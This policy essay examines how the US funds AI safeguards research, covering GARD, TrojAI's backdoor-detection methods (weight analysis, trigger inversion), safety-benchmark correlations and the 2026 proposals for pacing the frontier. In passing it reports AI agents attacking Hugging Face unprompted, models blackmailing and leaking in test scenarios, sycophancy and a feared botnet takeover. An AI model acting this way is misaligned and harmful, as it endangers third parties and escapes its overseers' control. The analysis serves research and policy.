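Much of American research funding follows an approach from the Second World War, when the engineer Vannevar Bush ran the government's science office. His staff signed about 2,500 contracts with universities and companies, paid their overheads and let the scientists run their own work. Ylli Bajraktari of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, describes the approach in *A New Endless Frontier* (SCSP, 2026): government funds research, universities make discoveries and industry applies them. Bajraktari argues that this no longer fits because industry now holds the frontier tools. A professor with a good idea and a generous grant may still have no suitable AI model to test it on.

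### What three earlier programmes achieved

DARPA created Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) after researchers altered a stop sign so that a machine read it as a 45 mph speed limit. Existing defences worked only against particular attacks, and DARPA (2019) wanted new ones that would work more broadly. In its description of the programme, DARPA called the field "increasingly pessimistic" about whether defenders could keep up with attackers (quoted in Route Fifty, *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense*, 2019).

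The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024, the programme's last year, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). In I-Connect007's *Intel Joins GA Tech in Darpa Program to Mitigate Machine Learning Attacks* (2020), Intel described its team's share as a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort. At $10 million a year for four years, the whole programme would have cost about $40 million, but annual spending often varies a lot over a programme's life.

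The clearest results are tools that anyone can use, listed in DARPA's *GARD*. They include a collection of images for testing physical attacks on object detectors and a testbed called Armory. Researchers can use Armory to test a defence against known attacks, then change the scenario to see whether the defence still works (DARPA, 2021). GARD's teams also improved an existing software library for attacking and defending AI models. DARPA passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's chief AI office, which could adapt them for military use.

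DARPA's GARD programme was better at producing ways to test defences against adversarial attacks than at producing a general defence. A DARPA official described its defences as state of the art, but ARI still considered adversarial robustness unsolved in 2026. That year, GAO's investigators got past the safeguards of four leading AI platforms. It would be unfair to blame GARD for the weaknesses of chatbots, however, because its best-known targets were image classifiers.

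IARPA's TrojAI programme, which started work in 2020, had the narrower goal of developing software that could detect trojans in finished models. A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden change that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen, such as a yellow sticky note on a stop sign. In 2022 IARPA added the goal of removing trojans.

The programme's best feature was its testing. Separate teams trained clean and sabotaged models and kept some of them secret. Researchers then submitted detectors to run on models they had never seen, and NIST hosted a public leaderboard. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, describe the two methods that emerged:

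- **Weight analysis** looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights. It is quick but becomes much less effective on large models.
- **Trigger inversion** works backwards to reconstruct the input that sets off the bad behaviour. It needs more computing but was arguably the more successful method.

The tests also showed that a detector could score well on one set of models and badly on another. The evaluators scored each detector by how often it rated a sabotaged model as more suspicious than a clean one, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In one round on language models, four teams scored 1.0. When the evaluators ran those teams' detectors on models whose trojans worked less reliably, the worst score was close to 0.5. But that set had only 12 models, and in an earlier round on question answering, the same kind of change lowered the median score by less than 0.05.

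Clean models also caused problems because they can learn false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which attackers can exploit and detectors can mistake for sabotage. Removing a trojan without damaging the model remains an unsolved problem, and Kristopher Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete for today's largest language models. Because Reese managed the programme, these admissions are more convincing than an outsider's complaints would be.

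Reese told SIGNAL Media, in *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'*, that TrojAI's teams had produced more than 150 publications. A group at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, outside the programme, used its data to develop a kind of firewall for AI models. The hoped-for commercial antivirus product for AI did not yet exist. IARPA's overall budget is secret, so outsiders cannot easily compare these results with their cost.

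NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme gave university researchers more freedom. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million of the programme's planned $20 million. The call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered teams up to $800,000 over three years or up to $1.5 million over four. NSF excluded projects that would improve safety mainly by making a system perform better at standard tasks, a useful rule for any funder that wants to avoid paying for capability research. It also excluded work on defences against attackers.

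NSF lists 11 projects funded in the first round. Most were about robots, vehicles, power networks and other systems that learn to control something, and only two were clearly about generative AI. The call came out three months after ChatGPT, so the programme was partly preparing for earlier kinds of AI. NSF said it would consider the programme a success if developers could explain why their systems were safe and support the explanation with rigorous evidence. There is little public evidence that developers of frontier models have changed their practice because of the programme, though the longest first-round projects can run until 2027.

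### Matching the method to the problem

None of the usual ways to spend research money suits every problem.

| Way of spending | Problem it suits | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| University grants | Basic science and training new researchers | The money arrives late, or the team has no access to current models |
| Programmes with a manager and a deadline | A hard goal that several teams can pursue against the same tests | Teams tune their methods to the tests, and work stops when the programme ends |
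| Fast grants | New ideas, repeat experiments and failures that have just appeared | The grant is too small to finish the work and nobody funds the next step |
| Prizes | A result that judges can check easily | The rules reward the wrong thing, or good teams cannot afford to enter |
| Purchase commitments | A product the government would buy if it existed | Officials specify the wrong product, or companies do not trust the promise |
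| Dedicated research organisations | Shared tools that need full-time engineers for years | A few donors dominate, or the organisation outlives its purpose |
| Government laboratories | Tests that need secret data or independence from companies | Pay is low, hiring is slow and priorities change with governments |
| Access to computing and models | Experiments by capable people who lack equipment | A company changes the model or withdraws access |

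University grants are slow partly because they take so much work to get and manage. Lead researchers spend almost half their time on grant paperwork, according to IFP's *Preparing for Launch*. Long grants suit doctoral students who need several years of support, but they are a poor way to fund research on a model that its developer will replace in six months.

For that kind of work, a small grant that arrives within weeks can be more useful than a large one that arrives next year. Kraprayoon cites an earlier NSF scheme for small exploratory grants in which more than 10% of projects had links to "transformative" results, but that figure means little without the equivalent for ordinary grants. Sabrina Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) offers a better comparison, between small companies ranked just above the cut-off for a US Department of Energy grant and those ranked just below it. An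 early grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of later attracting venture capital, from 10% to 19%. Larger grants at a later stage had little effect. The study supports giving small sums early to people who could not otherwise test an idea, though its findings come from energy start-ups, not university laboratories.

Prizes work best when everyone can agree on what counts as success. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, teams built AI systems that find and repair flaws in software. The organisers had planted flaws, so they knew the right answers. In the final, the systems found 54 of 70 known flaws and repaired 43, taking 45 minutes on average, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and repaired 11 of them. Each successful task cost about $152 in computing and model fees. That figure excludes salaries and the prizes,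 which came to $8.5 million for the top three teams alone.

A prize pays only for success, so the contestants bear the risk instead of the funder. If ten equally good teams compete for $20 million, each can expect to win $2 million on average. A university team that would have to spend $3 million to compete should stay out, and it may not have the money anyway. DARPA gave some small companies money in advance to take part in its challenge, which reduces this problem but means paying for some failures.

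Dedicated research organisations can offer engineers steady work without the pressure to publish or sell a product. FAR.AI, a non-profit in Berkeley that studies the safety of frontier models, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that it had secured more than $30 million from several funders. It expects to use the money to offer researchers long-term positions, and aims for three to five major technical breakthroughs by 2028. A public funder should ask what would count as a breakthrough before contributing.

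Funding is also less effective when researchers cannot get the models they need. TrojAI began in 2020, but its teams could start on large language models only after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023. Models with more than about seven billion weights remained outside the programme. A few companies' decisions about access so determined what an intelligence agency's researchers could study. A funder could avoid this by getting developers to agree, before it opens a competition, to provide their models and keep them available until the experiments end.

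### The proposals from Washington think tanks

Kraprayoon's 2025 memo for the Federation of American Scientists proposes a research consortium of government, universities and AI companies, led by DARPA and NSF. Companies would contribute models and computing credits. In return they would get government-funded researchers working on their problems, early access to results and the right to sell products based on them. The government could use the results for its own purposes without limit. The consortium would use flexible contracting powers that Congress has already given some agencies, and quick NSF grants would fund basic research. AI Forge, which DARPA opened to universities a year later, shares some of these features.

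The memo gives no cost for the consortium, but it puts a linked fellowship at about $40 million a year, including a budget for small, fast grants. Some fellows would be doctoral students and recent graduates, who would get financial support, computing and periods of work in government laboratories. The others would serve fixed terms running the grants. If half the $40 million went on grants of $200,000, they could make 100 a year. Kraprayoon thinks NSF could use its existing powers to start with a pilot of $5 million to $10 million, while agencies moved 5% to 10% of their AI research funds to security and assurance.

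Letting young researchers award the grants is a good idea, because they are more likely to know which experiments are now possible. But in a small field they will also know many of the applicants, and may later want jobs from them. To guard against favoritism, NSF could have someone from another field also approve each grant, and could publish what every project found, including the failures.

The Federation of American Scientists has also published a more expensive plan, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, to expand the government's AI testing centre, now called CAISSI. The expansion would cost an estimated $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. The first five years would therefore cost $490 million to $1.05 billion, or roughly $100 million to $210 million a year. CAISSI's current ceiling is $10 million.

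The enlarged centre would have 80 to 150 technical staff. They would test frontier models, conduct and fund research on alignment and control, and warn the President directly in an emergency. The plan also includes a small computing cluster secure enough to resist the most capable foreign states. The memo cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough for this kind of work. Even at $40,000 each, 512 chips would cost about $20 million, a small part of the set-up cost.

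The secure cluster is the riskiest part of the plan. Without it, the centre could not safely hold companies' model weights, and some tests would be impossible. But IFP's later plan allows two to three years just to make that level of security achievable. The Federation wanted the centre to reach full capacity by early 2027, which will not happen. Its more realistic fallback is for the centre to use classified computers at the Department of Energy's laboratories while engineers develop the secure cluster.

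The plan provides for evaluation better than most. The GAO would review the centre after three years and could recommend changing its size. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, would judge the quality of its technical work. These reviews are especially useful because the centre would both fund new test methods and use them on companies' models, so its staff might be slow to notice that a method they had funded did not work.

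IFP proposed several larger projects, which it calls moonshots, in its advice to the White House before the Action Plan came out. IFP did not put a price on them, so they are easier to compare by design than by value for money:

- **Interpretability:** a "grand challenge" on the scale of the Human Genome Project, with prizes for different kinds of discovery and commitments to buy methods that meet criteria set by defence and intelligence agencies.
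- **Hardware security:** a prize for tamper-resistant cases that protect AI chips without slowing them much, with industry sharing the cost.
- **Verified software:** data, research and trials to make it practical for AI to prove that important software contains no errors of a specified kind.
- **A secure data centre:** a pilot, built and run by the Pentagon, that could withstand routine attacks by the best foreign hackers.

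The hardware prize fits its problem well because judges can give attackers a fixed time to break into each case and measure how much the chips slow down. Verified software is also a good candidate for a prize, because a computer can check a proof. It took people five years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system, and AI has since become much better at proofs.

The interpretability challenge is harder to design because researchers have not agreed on what it would mean to finish explaining a model, whereas scientists on the Human Genome Project knew they had about three billion letters of DNA to read and could tell how many were left. A prize for the most convincing explanation could reward a method that also produces convincing explanations of a network with random weights. It would be safer to offer prizes for tasks such as finding a fault that another team has hidden in a model,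 or predicting how a model will behave after a specific change inside it. Grants would still have to pay for the slower work of deciding what a good explanation is.

### Does public money add to private research?

Public research money can replace private money or attract more of it, for example by producing discoveries that companies want to develop. Simply comparing industries does not show which has happened, because governments often spend most in promising fields where companies are also investing.

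The best-known medical study, *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin, Li and Sampat, 2019), gets around this by using a quirk in how the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awards grants. Committees organised by scientific field score the applications, but institutes organised by disease pay for them. Similar applications can therefore succeed or fail depending on which institute's budget they fall under. The economists compared research areas that got more or less money for this reason, and traced the grants to company patents through the papers the patents cited. An extra $10 million of NIH money led to about 2.7 more private patents. ARI cites the NIH as a case of public money that did not crowd out private investment. This study supports that view, but it measures patents, which can rise even when a company cuts its research spending.

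In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2019), Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen studied defence research spending, using data on industries in rich countries and on French companies. Military research budgets often change because of wars and elections rather than because a particular industry is about to boom, so the economists used those changes to isolate the effect of public money. They found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led companies to spend about 5% to 6% more of their own money on research. If a government spends $100 million on research in an industry and companies spend $400 million, another $10 million from the government would lead companies to spend roughly $20 million to $24 million more.

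Other studies are less encouraging. Scott Wallsten (2000) found that research grants from a US programme for small businesses replaced the companies' own research spending dollar for dollar. Officials had picked projects likely to succeed, many of which could probably have found money elsewhere. Austan Goolsbee (1998) found that federal research spending raised the pay of scientists and engineers, especially in defence-related fields. The same money then buys less work, so Goolsbee estimated that standard studies overstate the benefits of research funding by 30% to 50%.

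The Federation of American Scientists' *Research Agenda* (2026) explains why such results vary so much. Researchers rarely establish what would have happened without the money, and those who do have mostly answered narrow questions. The studies differ on the average effect, but they more consistently suggest that a funder should look for good projects that would not happen otherwise, which may not be the ones most certain to succeed.

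### A field short of people and chips

These findings do not apply straightforwardly to safeguards research. The defence study covers increases of roughly 10%, while a US budget of $1 billion a year would be many times what the government spends on safeguards now. The study also counts all private research in an industry. If AI companies responded to public grants by spending more on research of every kind, most of the extra money might go to capabilities.

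The shortage of senior researchers is a more immediate problem. Suppose a funder doubles a $50 million salary budget, but competition between employers raises pay by 25%. The larger budget then pays for only 60% more researchers. If half of the new recruits come from safety teams at AI companies and nobody replaces them there, the field grows by only half the number hired. Moving a researcher out of a company might still have some value, because a university or public institute can publish results that embarrass a developer.

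Goolsbee's finding may not always hold. Moretti and colleagues found that much of the extra private spending in their study went to hiring more research staff, not just raising pay, so the supply of researchers can grow, though it takes time. If 300 experienced people could each train two newcomers a year, the field would need almost three years to add the 1,700 researchers that a $1 billion budget could support. It therefore makes sense to fund Kraprayoon's fellowship early, even though students will produce few results at first.

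The shortage of computing is different because a government can buy chips as soon as manufacturers have them to sell. Small teams rarely get good prices, and most cannot keep a large cluster busy. A shared public cluster would solve both problems for work on open models. For work on private models, computing credits from the company that owns the model may be the only option, but they are weak support if the company can also decide which experiments to allow. A funder could ask the company for a fixed amount of access and have outside scientists choose the projects.

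Research budgets can grow too fast. Congress doubled the NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003, from about $14 billion to $27 billion, and universities built laboratories and took on more young scientists. When the growth stopped, more people were competing for the money, and within a few years the share of successful applications had fallen from about a third to about a fifth. Safeguards research could have the same problem on a smaller scale if Congress approved a large sum after an AI disaster and lost interest two years later.

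A funder can check for crowding out while the programme is running. It can ask applicants whom they plan to hire, where those people work now, and what the team would do without the grant. It can also follow the applicants who narrowly miss out, as Howell did. If most of them do the research they proposed with someone else's money, the grants are probably paying for work that would have happened anyway.

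## Does safeguards research also speed up capabilities?

Some safeguards research also leads to advances in capabilities, which are called capability spillovers. A grant intended to gain time may therefore bring dangerous systems closer.

Safeguards research can speed up capabilities in two ways. First, a method meant to make a model safer may also make it more useful. An agent that asks before taking a risky step causes fewer accidents and also wastes less of its user's time on unwanted work. Second, a company that can trust a model sooner can release it sooner, and the resulting revenue and investment pay for more chips and researchers. A safeguard can have this second effect without making the model more capable. For example, OpenAI's repair of the weakness that SecureBio had found in GPT-6.2 Astra did not improve the model's abilities, but it may have removed a reason to delay the release.

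### Training from human feedback

The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It trains a model on answers scored by a second model, which has learned to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017 because they wanted to teach goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write as a formula. In one experiment, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Some of the developers saw the method as a first step towards supervising systems whose work is hard to judge.

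Training language models on human feedback made them both safer and more useful as products. In 2022, OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For a full-size model, the feedback training took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. The feedback-trained models also invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 when they had to work from a supplied text. OpenAI then used the method in ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

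Researchers still disagree about whether this was good for safety overall. In an early 2023 debate on the forum LessWrong, one critic guessed that ChatGPT had led to roughly $10 billion in extra investment in AI capabilities, and gave RLHF most of the credit. A researcher who had helped develop RLHF replied that training on well-written sample conversations would have worked about as well. The researcher thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and the public had not noticed how good language models had become.

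The critic's best evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose erratic behaviour made it look hopeless as a product. This evidence depends on an outsider's guess that Microsoft trained the chatbot without RLHF. If the guess was right, RLHF must have mattered a great deal.

The two sides were closer on the numbers. The critic put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was 2% to 5% of it. The researcher accepted that this was plausible, and estimated that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed artificial general intelligence by one to four weeks. The critic thought each extra dollar had three to five times the effect of ordinary AI investment, because more of the money went directly towards general intelligence, and also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. These remain guesses, because nobody can test what would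 have happened without ChatGPT.

Most research brings a result forward instead of making it possible, so the other argument from the critic's side is too simple. It holds that safety researchers achieved nothing by developing RLHF if companies would have adopted it anyway, and are responsible for the acceleration if not. If safety researchers brought RLHF forward by a year, they deserve credit for a year of better-behaved models and of experience with those models' faults, and blame for whatever acceleration came with it. That trade looks reasonable if the acceleration was only a few weeks, but much worse if ChatGPT started a race that would otherwise have begun years later.

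### The Safetywashing study

RLHF is one case, and a funder needs to know how common such overlaps are. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines the related question of whether models score better on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety progress.

They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. Their capability score was the weighted combination of those tests that best separated the models, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then compared how the models ranked on this score with how they ranked on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, −100% means one is the reverse of the other, and 0% means they are unrelated.

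| What the benchmark is meant to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with human preferences | Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench | 62.1%, 78.7% |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA, QuALITY | 77.7%, 88.8% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Confidence that matches accuracy | Calibration error | 20.1% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (attempts to get past a model's safeguards) | Three kinds of attack | −28.4% to −42.8% |
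| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and hacking | WMDP | −81.1% to −87.5% |

For comparison, the average correlation between general ability tests was 67.5%. About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. Small choices about measurement mattered a lot. The Brier score, another common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because it also rewards correct answers.

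Ren and colleagues concluded that safety researchers should focus on problems that building larger models will not solve. They also warned that researchers applying for grants have an incentive to describe capability work as safety work.

The study shows that capable models do well on some safety tests, but it does not directly measure whether safety research makes models more capable. GPQA, for instance, is a hard science exam that researchers use in oversight experiments. A debate experiment can keep the same judge and the same exam, and measure how much the debate helps. The exam's correlation with capability is then weak evidence about the value of debate. Ren and colleagues knew about this defence, but they thought researchers would stop holding the model fixed once a benchmark became popular.

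Developers also tend to use both more computing and more safety training for newer models, so the two can rise together without one causing the other. The correlations can also change. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the study, acknowledges that TruthfulQA had tracked capability less closely among weaker models.

#### Later results

The closest thing to a replication is *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which covers newer models that work as agents. It used two exams, one of them GPQA, to measure general knowledge in about 20 models from 2024 and 2025. On the same scale as before, knowledge had a correlation of 60% with success at customer-service tasks, 8% with resistance to jailbreaks, and −44% with refraining from blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. In an extended set of about 40 models, the last two correlations were 34% and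 −16%, although the changes could be due to chance. Models from different developers often had similar knowledge but very different safety scores.

Wang and colleagues also found that small samples can easily mislead. Two safety benchmarks appeared to conflict among their first seven models, with a correlation of −64%, but the correlation was 2% among 18 models.

Results from other recent benchmarks vary. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily agents choose dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 10% between general ability and safety. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but slightly lower on safety. *LPS-Bench* (2026), however, found that models that follow instructions better are generally safer on long computer tasks. The 2024 percentages are therefore a poor guide to today's models, but the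 advice to measure the correlation for each benchmark still seems right.

### Which technologies should come first?

If some research speeds up both dangerous and protective technologies, a funder can try to influence which arrive first. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, called this differential technological development. He argued that a ban on a profitable technology will probably not stop everyone from developing it, but that people can affect how fast and in what order technologies arrive. He recommended slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, that means having vaccines and sensors before biological weapons spread.

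Technologies are often hard to classify as protective or dangerous. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) points out that a missile shield looks defensive but might tempt its owner to strike first. Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies worth promoting included superintelligence because it could help with other dangers, but few people who worry about AI would include it now. Nielsen considers it plausible that some alignment work has hastened superintelligence, and recommends that independent people with different backgrounds regularly reassess what counts as protective.

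The idea reached federal research policy partly through the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Its advice to the White House, *Catalyzing a Golden Age* (2025), applies the principle without using Bostrom's term. It asks the government to invest in AI-assisted vaccine discovery before AI can help engineer biological weapons, and in automated repair of important software before AI can hack at a superhuman level.

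IFP named the idea as an influence two months later, in the essay *Preparing for Launch*, but criticised the original version for considering the risks of new technologies but not what people lose when progress stalls. This criticism is a little unfair to Bostrom, whose definition covers beneficial technologies in general. Still, it explains why the advice also includes $350 million over five years for a database to help AI find new antibiotics. *Preparing for Launch* also warns against acting too early. Proving the security of all the software in critical infrastructure would have been ruinously expensive in 2025, but better AI could make it affordable, so the government could begin by fixing its slow procurement rules.

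### A test for grant reviewers

Reviewers can compare a project with what would have happened without it, even if they cannot predict every grant's long-run effect. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) asks safety researchers to report a method's effect on general capabilities alongside its effect on safety, and to aim for larger safety gains than ordinary progress would have brought.

Suppose models typically gain 4 points on a safety test for every 10 points they gain in general ability. One method adds 10 points of ability and 5 of safety. Another adds no ability and 3 points of safety. The first method raises the safety score more, but 4 of its 5 points would normally have come with the extra ability, so it adds only 1 point of additional safety, compared with 3 for the second.

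The calculation leaves out the commercial route, so a reviewer needs to ask further questions. The table applies them to one area with high spillover and one with low spillover. Answers without figures are judgements.

| Question for the reviewer | Training on human preferences | Resistance to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Do more capable models score better anyway? | Yes, with correlations of 62% to 79% in 2024 | Not reliably; −43% to −28% in 2024, and 8% to 34% in 2026 |
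| With the same starting model, what happens to general usefulness? | It rises a great deal | It changes little, or falls if the model refuses harmless requests |
| Would success help companies release or sell more? | Yes, for almost every product | Sometimes, if weak safeguards are delaying a release |
| Would companies soon do the work themselves? | Mostly | Partly, since rare attacks mainly harm outsiders |

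Given these answers, a reviewer should normally reject a proposal to improve preference training in general. A narrower proposal, such as a study of when preference training teaches models to flatter, could still deserve funding, because the more capable models in the 2024 study flattered more. The jailbreak proposal should usually pass if the applicants agree to report its effect on general ability.

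Even research on hardware security has some commercial spillover. Tamper-resistant cases for AI chips don't make models more capable, but IFP also wants chips whose location the government can verify, partly so that American companies can keep exporting them to allied and neutral countries. Those exports would put more computing power into use. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) argues that funders should be more reluctant to support research that does harm as well as good. That is sensible, but a funder who rejected all research with spillover would have very little left to support.

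### When a spillover is welcome

A safeguard only helps if developers use it, and they are more likely to use one that makes their models more useful. Suppose method A would prevent half of the serious accidents in systems that use it but makes models slower, so companies use it in only 5% of their systems. Method B would prevent a fifth and makes models more useful, so companies use it in 90%. If accidents are spread evenly across systems, A prevents 2.5% of all serious accidents and B prevents 18%. B is the better choice unless the added usefulness speeds up AI development enough to cancel the difference.

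But if B is profitable, companies may develop it without a grant. Public money is therefore best spent on a method that is cheap to adopt but unprofitable to develop.

DARPA expects AI Forge's research to speed up the adoption of AI, and it treats this spillover as a goal. Faster adoption may be worthwhile, particularly if an agency replaces an unreliable model with a dependable one. But it also brings AI companies more revenue, some of which will pay for more capable models. Whenever DARPA revises the programme's challenges, it could also assess how each project has affected general capabilities.

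## Can safeguards research keep up with capabilities?

A safeguards project that does not advance capabilities can still fail if its results come too late. In 2026, several leading AI developers began to argue that more research would not be enough without pacing, which means limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safeguards have time to develop.

More funding can sometimes make up for a lack of time. Suppose researchers need three years to develop a safeguard, but models will become dangerous without it in two years. If doubling the budget makes the work 40% faster, the safeguard will be only about two months late. But if half of the work, such as training new researchers, can't be sped up with more funding, the safeguard will be about seven months late even with double the budget. The case for pacing is much stronger in the second situation.

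### Three positions

The Trump administration comes closest to the view that a government should fund safeguards and let capabilities advance without restraint. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump has vowed not to "stifle" a technology he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution. The vice president prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, makes the commercial argument that companies have to earn trust through safety. People who hold this view also point to the harm a slowdown would do. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) calls the construction of AI infrastructure the most expensive bet of its kind in history, with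 enormous economic and geopolitical stakes.

Anthropic's chief executive wants to slow the development of AI capabilities and use the time gained to work on safeguards (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Amodei gives two reasons for taking this position in September. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of more capable agents with similar faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The essay's opening argument gives no calculation to support this judgement, but it is specific enough to check against events.

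Amodei thinks that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently, so researchers could have learned little about those problems from them. Current models show both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. An extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could therefore greatly reduce the risk, if researchers use it for alignment. Someone who opposes slowing down could reply that next year's models will teach researchers even more, but that argument weakens as models become able to do serious harm while researchers study them.

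Others want to halt the most advanced work until safeguards are proven. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Scientific consensus is an easier standard to meet than mathematical proof. Advocates of an international treaty to this effect concede that it would give up useful capabilities and the American lead, and that inspections could leak sensitive information, but they think a race to superintelligence would be worse.

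Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a halt is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and careful developers can make it safe. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Amodei and the supporters of a halt therefore disagree mainly about what developers should do while the evidence is inconclusive.

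### The proposals of 2026

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signers, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Of the first 1,134 signers, 533 worked at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter as companies, according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank.

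The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for pacing AI progress. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown or say what the tools should be. A government that wants capabilities to advance quickly could still agree, since it would give up little by having the means to slow down without using them. Much of the request is for safeguards research, because nobody could enforce an international limit without compute verification.

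Some signers went further. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called for a coordinated slowdown, Axios reported. Pachocki later wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). Pachocki hoped companies would slow down voluntarily until they shared safety standards.

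Amodei's September plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and training.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second needs government support because some forms of coordination between competitors raise legal problems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk responded favourably.

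#### The White House accord

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, together with executives from Nvidia and five AI developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator independently checks the monitoring too, and a committee of independent directors makes sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

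Trump called the accord morally binding. It creates no legal requirements, though it says laws might eventually make sense. Amodei called it only "a start". David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, treated the matter as settled and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, Basu reported.

The accord could still reduce risk. An outside auditor might have found the Medicare breach before OpenAI did in its retrospective review. But a company can pass all four layers while developing new capabilities as fast as it likes.

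#### Laws and limits

In November, Amodei proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. The government could block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If reaching the most dangerous systems took six generations of models, 90-day waits would add at most about 18 months, and less if researchers made good progress with the older model in the meantime.

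Sacks called this plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that companies shape rules to serve their own interests. The objection has some force because large companies can bear a fixed cost more easily. Compliance costing $50 million a year would take half of a $100 million research budget, but only 0.25% of a $20 billion one. A limit on progress could also preserve the lead of whichever company was ahead when the limit began. But very few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so a law that applied only to them would affect few small competitors.

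Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race raises the risks but objects to letting the industry police itself. Karpf points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when it asked for a slower one. Karpf wants more outside control and Sacks wants less, but both distrust limits that companies design for themselves. A public testing centre with enough staff to set and measure the limits itself would partly answer both objections.

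On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise that limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

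Pachocki suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options, so a lower figure is better. Perplexity is an understandable choice because it takes little compute to calculate and does not depend on a particular exam.

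Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward success. This objection is serious because a company could train a model to become a far better hacker while barely changing how well it predicts text, which is what perplexity measures.

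#### Minimum shares for safety

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, published detailed proposals a week after the July letter. Its *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options for US law.

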